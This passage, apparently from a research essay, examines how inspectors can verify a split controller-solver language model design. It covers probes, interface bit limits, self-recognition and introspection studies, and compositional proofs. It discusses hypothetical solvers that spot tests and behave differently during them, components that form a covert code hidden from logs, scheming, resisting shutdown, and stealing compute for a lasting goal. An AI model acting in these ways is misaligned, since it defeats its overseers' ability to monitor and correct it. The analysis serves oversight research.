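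An inspector could use such a graph to check a suspicious decision, and might find, for example, that features for repeated text contributed heavily to a choice of stop-think. But the graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also explains that each graph covers a single prompt, so a thousand runs with 50 decisions each would need 50,000 graphs.

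According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the method also holds the network's attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the network drew on some earlier words and not others. This is a serious gap for a controller whose job is to notice the important passage in a long piece of reasoning. The same paper tries to reduce the human labour of grouping and labelling features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns in the graphs of faulty reasoning steps, so inspectors may eventually flag suspicious decisions without reading every graph.

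Inspectors can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the controller represents who will read the answer, by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the network's activity. A probe works better than asking the network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a language model nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. A random guess would be right 11.1% of the time.

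| Stage of training (OLMo 3 32B) | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model contained the information but couldn't report it, so a controller that reports lacking some information may still contain it. The result also depends on where the experimenters intervene. When they altered activity at a later layer of the released model, its own accuracy fell to 37.7%.

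A successful probe can also mislead. The probe already reached 37.2% before training, when the network's weights were random. An untrained network has learned nothing about its own activity, so a successful probe shows that information is present but doesn't establish that the network uses it. Rubin and colleagues accept this limit for their trained models as well.

Researchers can find out whether a controller with 4 billion parameters contains certain information, and they can get an approximate account of its individual decisions. They can't yet produce an account that covers every case, as the 20 rows do.

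### How much the interface can carry

A narrow interface lets an inspector prove something about a controller without understanding it. A choice among four actions carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so over 50 decisions a controller can send the solver at most

$$50 \times \log_2 4 = 100 \text{ bits}$$

which is enough for about 20 letters of text. This limit holds however clever the controller is and whatever it knows.

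The true figure for MetaCtrl is lower because it usually chooses to continue. On the AIME problems, it intervened in 20.9% of its decisions with the 7B solver. At that rate, a decision carries most information if the three interventions are equally common, which gives

$$-0.209\log_2 0.209 - 0.791\log_2 0.791 + 0.209\log_2 3 \approx 1.07 \text{ bits}$$

or about 54 bits over 50 decisions. The controller can't send extra information through its timing either, because Wen and colleagues call it only when the solver reaches certain paragraph breaks.

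Free text carries far more. An instruction of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry

$$100 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 1{,}661 \text{ bits}$$

Ordinary English carries much less information than this limit allows, because most sequences of tokens make no sense. But Meta's controller can write many instructions and attach earlier results to each. Dahal and colleagues record which stored results the controller supplied for each new piece of work. An inspector can use this record to trace how work built on earlier work, though the researchers caution that it may not capture every channel of information.

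The number of bits in a message doesn't measure its importance. The controller could use a single bit to tell the solver whether it is in a test, provided the solver knows what the bit means. A solver that trained alone can only take the controller's sentences at face value. If the two trained together, the solver could learn that an early request for brevity usually comes with certain kinds of problem, and the four actions would become a code. The limit of 100 bits would still hold, but the log would no longer show what the messages meant to the solver.

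### Three ways for the solver to learn about itself

The controller's messages can give the solver information about itself. MetaCtrl's stop-think action informs the solver about its current state by signaling that its reasoning is sufficient. A free-text controller can reveal much more. If it writes "your last two proofs failed at the same lemma", the solver receives a record of its own performance.

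A language model that reasons step by step can learn about itself from its own output, because it keeps rereading what it has written. The text shows what it has tried and how far it has got, even if no controller sends it a message. The solver may also recognise the text as its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as the models read various answers to the same questions. In each of the five models compared, uncertainty was lowest when the model read its own answers.

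This effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It was also almost absent in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It appeared once developers fine-tuned the model to act as an assistant, and further training strengthened it. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. A network could have such a signal without any concept of itself, but the signal does distinguish the model's own text from other text.

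A solver that can recognize text it didn't write might also detect the sentences a controller inserts, even if engineers never mention the controller.

If engineers train the solver and controller together on a shared reward, the solver benefits from anticipating how the controller will react to its text. For example, it might learn that confident wording leads the controller to stop early. It would then have some knowledge of its outputs and their effects, but only their effects on the controller.

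Fine-tuning can also give models knowledge of their own tendencies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports on earlier work in which models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) mentions a model that was trained to write insecure code and described its code as insecure.

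A solver trained separately may still have a partial self-model before it is connected to a controller. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that developers train assistants to satisfy users, and that a model benefits from representing what those users expect of it. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but G. and Lindsey's results fit it, since ordinary assistant training was enough to produce the effect they found.

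### What experiments show about models' self-knowledge

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models can recognise their own text, which looks like the easiest kind of self-knowledge to test. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With 500-word texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

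*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that how well models recognise their own writing depends heavily on how they are tested. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They also tended to claim the text they considered better, which gives a strong model a high score against weak ones even if it can't recognise its own writing. After a statistical adjustment for differences in ability, 21 of 23 model set-ups still did better than chance at choosing between two texts in the main format. Fine-tuning on one version of the test generally improved performance on others, so a solver could learn a transferable skill from a narrow task.

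Even reliable recognition of one's own text needn't involve remembering writing it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes such recognition as attribution based on regularities in the text, which is also how a careful reader might identify a forgotten essay as their own. This still counts as a leak in the divided design, because the solver can use the information.

Researchers reserve the term *privileged access* for cases where a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly reported its *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model may have been guessing from the text rather than introspecting, since it generally reported a low temperature when it had to write a factual sentence.

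Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for privileged access by inserting a pattern for a concept directly into a model's activity. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In another experiment, he put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. The model normally called the word an accident, but it called the word intentional if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's response must have depended on something besides the text. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable.

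Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an inserted concept shows awareness of an intervention. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept, but nobody directly altered its internal activity. Four open models often wrongly reported insertions in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models may only have detected that something was odd.

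A solver's knowledge of its own ability matters more for controlling computation. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. Both kinds of probe usually did equally well, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions where the models differed, probes using the model's own activity did about 5% better for factual recall but no better for mathematics. An outside controller may therefore be at little disadvantage in mathematics, but for factual recall the solver's activity contains some information about its reliability that another model's activity lacks.

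Other results are just as divided. Models in *Looking Inward* (2024) learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data, but struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested 21 open models on grammar and related knowledge and found no such advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models without special training for it. The overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

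However, an engineer who wants a solver without self-knowledge has to exclude every usable self-model, including one the solver infers from ordinary text, so privileged access is the wrong standard for the divided design. Current models can infer their situation from text. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes a Google DeepMind research update in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified test scenarios as artificial. The evidence for reliable introspection is weak, but the evidence that large assistant models have some self-knowledge is good enough that nobody should assume a solver built from one has none.

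### Guarantees that depend on the solver

Engineers use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to prove things about a whole system from its parts. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. Engineers check each component separately, then check that every assumption follows from the other components' guarantees. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

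*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies this to machines that contain a neural network. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\psi(N) \;\;\text{and}\;\; \forall f\,\big[\psi(f) \Rightarrow \text{the system with } f \text{ is safe}\big] \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{the system with } N \text{ is safe}$$

where $N$ is the actual network and $\psi$ is a specification. Engineers prove that the system would be safe with any component that meets the specification, then show that this network meets it.

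Suppose a controller releases an answer only when the solver reports a chance of at least 0.75 that it is right. If the reported chance is never more than 0.05 too high, every released answer has a true chance of at least 0.70. An inspector can prove this from the controller's rule in one line. It is harder to prove $\psi(N)$, that the solver's reports are always that accurate, because nobody can read the solver. Dahal and colleagues found that one model's ratings of its own proofs were close to guesswork.

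Specialised programs can prove some properties of neural networks, but the same work on verification identifies only one earlier attempt to prove a whole machine safe in this compositional way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a vision component that guarantees a bounded error in its estimates. That is a much simpler guarantee than one that a system will judge its own answers accurately on any question in medicine or law.

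Engineers can test the solver instead. If they check 300 groups of similar questions and never find the reported chances too high, they can be 95% confident that the chances are too high in fewer than about 1% of such groups. This figure applies only to questions like those tested. A solver that can detect tests could also overstate the chances less often during them.

An inspector can prove from the controller and interface, without assuming anything about the solver, that the pair will run at most ten passes, release one answer and send the solver no more than 100 bits. These guarantees are an advantage of a small controller, but they cover only how much the system computes and communicates. Guarantees about whether the answers are true, or how they affect readers, require an assumption about the solver.

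Inspecting the controller alone cannot establish that it holds all the self-knowledge. Suppose engineers want to show that a free-text controller never tells the solver anything about the solver. The controller might repeat a self-description from the solver's reports, so the engineers must assume that the reports contain none. To justify that assumption, they must assume that the controller has told the solver nothing about itself. This circularity is harmless if the solver starts with no self-knowledge and each part passes on no self-description at the next step as long as the other has passed on none so far. But if training has already given the solver a self-model, the proof fails at the first step.

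Inspectors can check the solver and the controller correctly on their own and still miss a property of the combined system, such as an actor-critic system's incentive to influence the world. They therefore also have to test the two together.

### What would happen if engineers swapped the controller

Supporters have a good reply to much of this, even if they grant that the solver and controller together are an agent with distributed self-knowledge. As long as that knowledge depends on the controller, engineers can remove it by replacing the controller. Nobody can do the same with an undivided network whose self-knowledge is mixed up with everything else.

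Wen and colleagues carried out part of the necessary test when they moved MetaCtrl to new solvers and tried another language model as the controller. They measured accuracy and length, but to test the supporters' claim, experimenters would have to measure self-knowledge before and after a swap.

Researchers could start with a solver and a controller that has learned how often this solver makes mistakes, then replace the controller with an uninformed one that sends the same four messages just as often, but at random. The solver must restart with an empty record so that it can't reread what the old controller told it. A third arrangement would use an outside model that sees the same text as the solver, to show how much can be inferred without access to the solver.

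In each arrangement, the experimenters would try to predict the solver's mistakes, using answers to their questions and probes of the internal activity. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented figures for the share of correct predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Supporters are right | Half the advantage stays in the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with its original controller | 80% | 80% |
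| Solver with an uninformed controller | 60% | 70% |
| Outside model that sees the same text | 60% | 60% |

The swap removes all of the pair's advantage over an outsider in the middle column, while the solver keeps half of it in the right-hand column. A smaller remainder would be harder to detect. The experimenters would need about 1,500 questions for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% from 60% at the usual significance level.

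Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest using factual questions on which the solver and the outside model differ, because mathematics questions might not reveal private knowledge that the solver has. The experimenters should repeat the test for the other kinds of self-knowledge. They could ask the solver to pick out its own text from texts of similar quality, to predict what readers will do with its answer, and to say whether it is being tested. They should also compare a solver trained alone with one trained alongside the controller.

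The uninformed controller would probably remove the record of the run and the statistics about mistakes, but not the solver's ability to recognise its own text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found signs of that ability at almost every layer of the networks it examined. Engineers might try to suppress the ability inside the solver. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work that found a pattern of activity researchers could adjust to make a model claim or deny that it wrote a text. But suppressing what a model says about a text may leave the underlying information in place, as Rubin and colleagues' experiment shows.

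The supporters' reply has another weakness even if the swap works perfectly. The uninformed controller makes poor decisions because it has no information about the solver. To restore performance, engineers would let it collect statistics on the solver's mistakes, which would give the pair back the self-knowledge the swap removed. They could instead install a fixed rule and accept some wasted passes. Swapping the controller therefore lets engineers choose how much self-knowledge the pair has, but reducing it makes the pair's decisions worse.

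### Narrow goals and lasting ones

How much this matters for safety depends on what the pair is trying to achieve. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several systems might form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone. They cite work suggesting that agents could combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. MetaCtrl and its solver may also form a single agent, but its only goal would be to balance correct answers against token use, so proving that a pair is an agent doesn't show that it is dangerous.

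The running example can put numbers on the difference between a bounded task and a lasting one. Suppose engineers reward the composite for right answers to the next 10,000 problems instead of just one. At 0.75 per problem, and ignoring the cost of passes, a shutdown would cost it 7,500. Using another company's computer to raise its chance from 0.75 to 0.85 would be worth

$$10{,}000 \times (0.85 - 0.75) = 1{,}000$$

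so the penalty of 5 that deterred the original controller from such a theft would no longer work.

Self-knowledge also becomes more dangerous when a system has lasting goals. To resist a shutdown deliberately, the composite has to represent that people can switch it off. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes a similar point about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A schemer has to know its own goals and anticipate what observers will think. If engineers could keep that knowledge out of the composite, such planning would be much harder. A system with a lasting goal could still do harm without that knowledge, for instance by choosing whichever medical advice makes patients most compliant.

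Removing self-knowledge also makes a solver harder to inspect. Lindsey notes that introspection might help a model deceive people, but could also let it answer accurately about its own reasoning. A solver with no self-knowledge can't explain why it gave an answer, so inspectors have to rely on other methods.

Inspectors can't tell from a log whether the controller's goal is narrow. A controller whose only goal is right answers may make the same choices for years as one that gives right answers so that people will keep using it. Inspectors can try to distinguish them by changing the consequences. For example, at 0.75, when another pass is worth −0.02, they could tell the controller that systems which run the extra pass will stay in service. A controller with only the narrow goal will still release the answer, while one that aims to stay in service will order the pass unless it suspects a test.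 The controller with 20 rows doesn't need this test because it has no input that could carry the news, but the solver may still need it.
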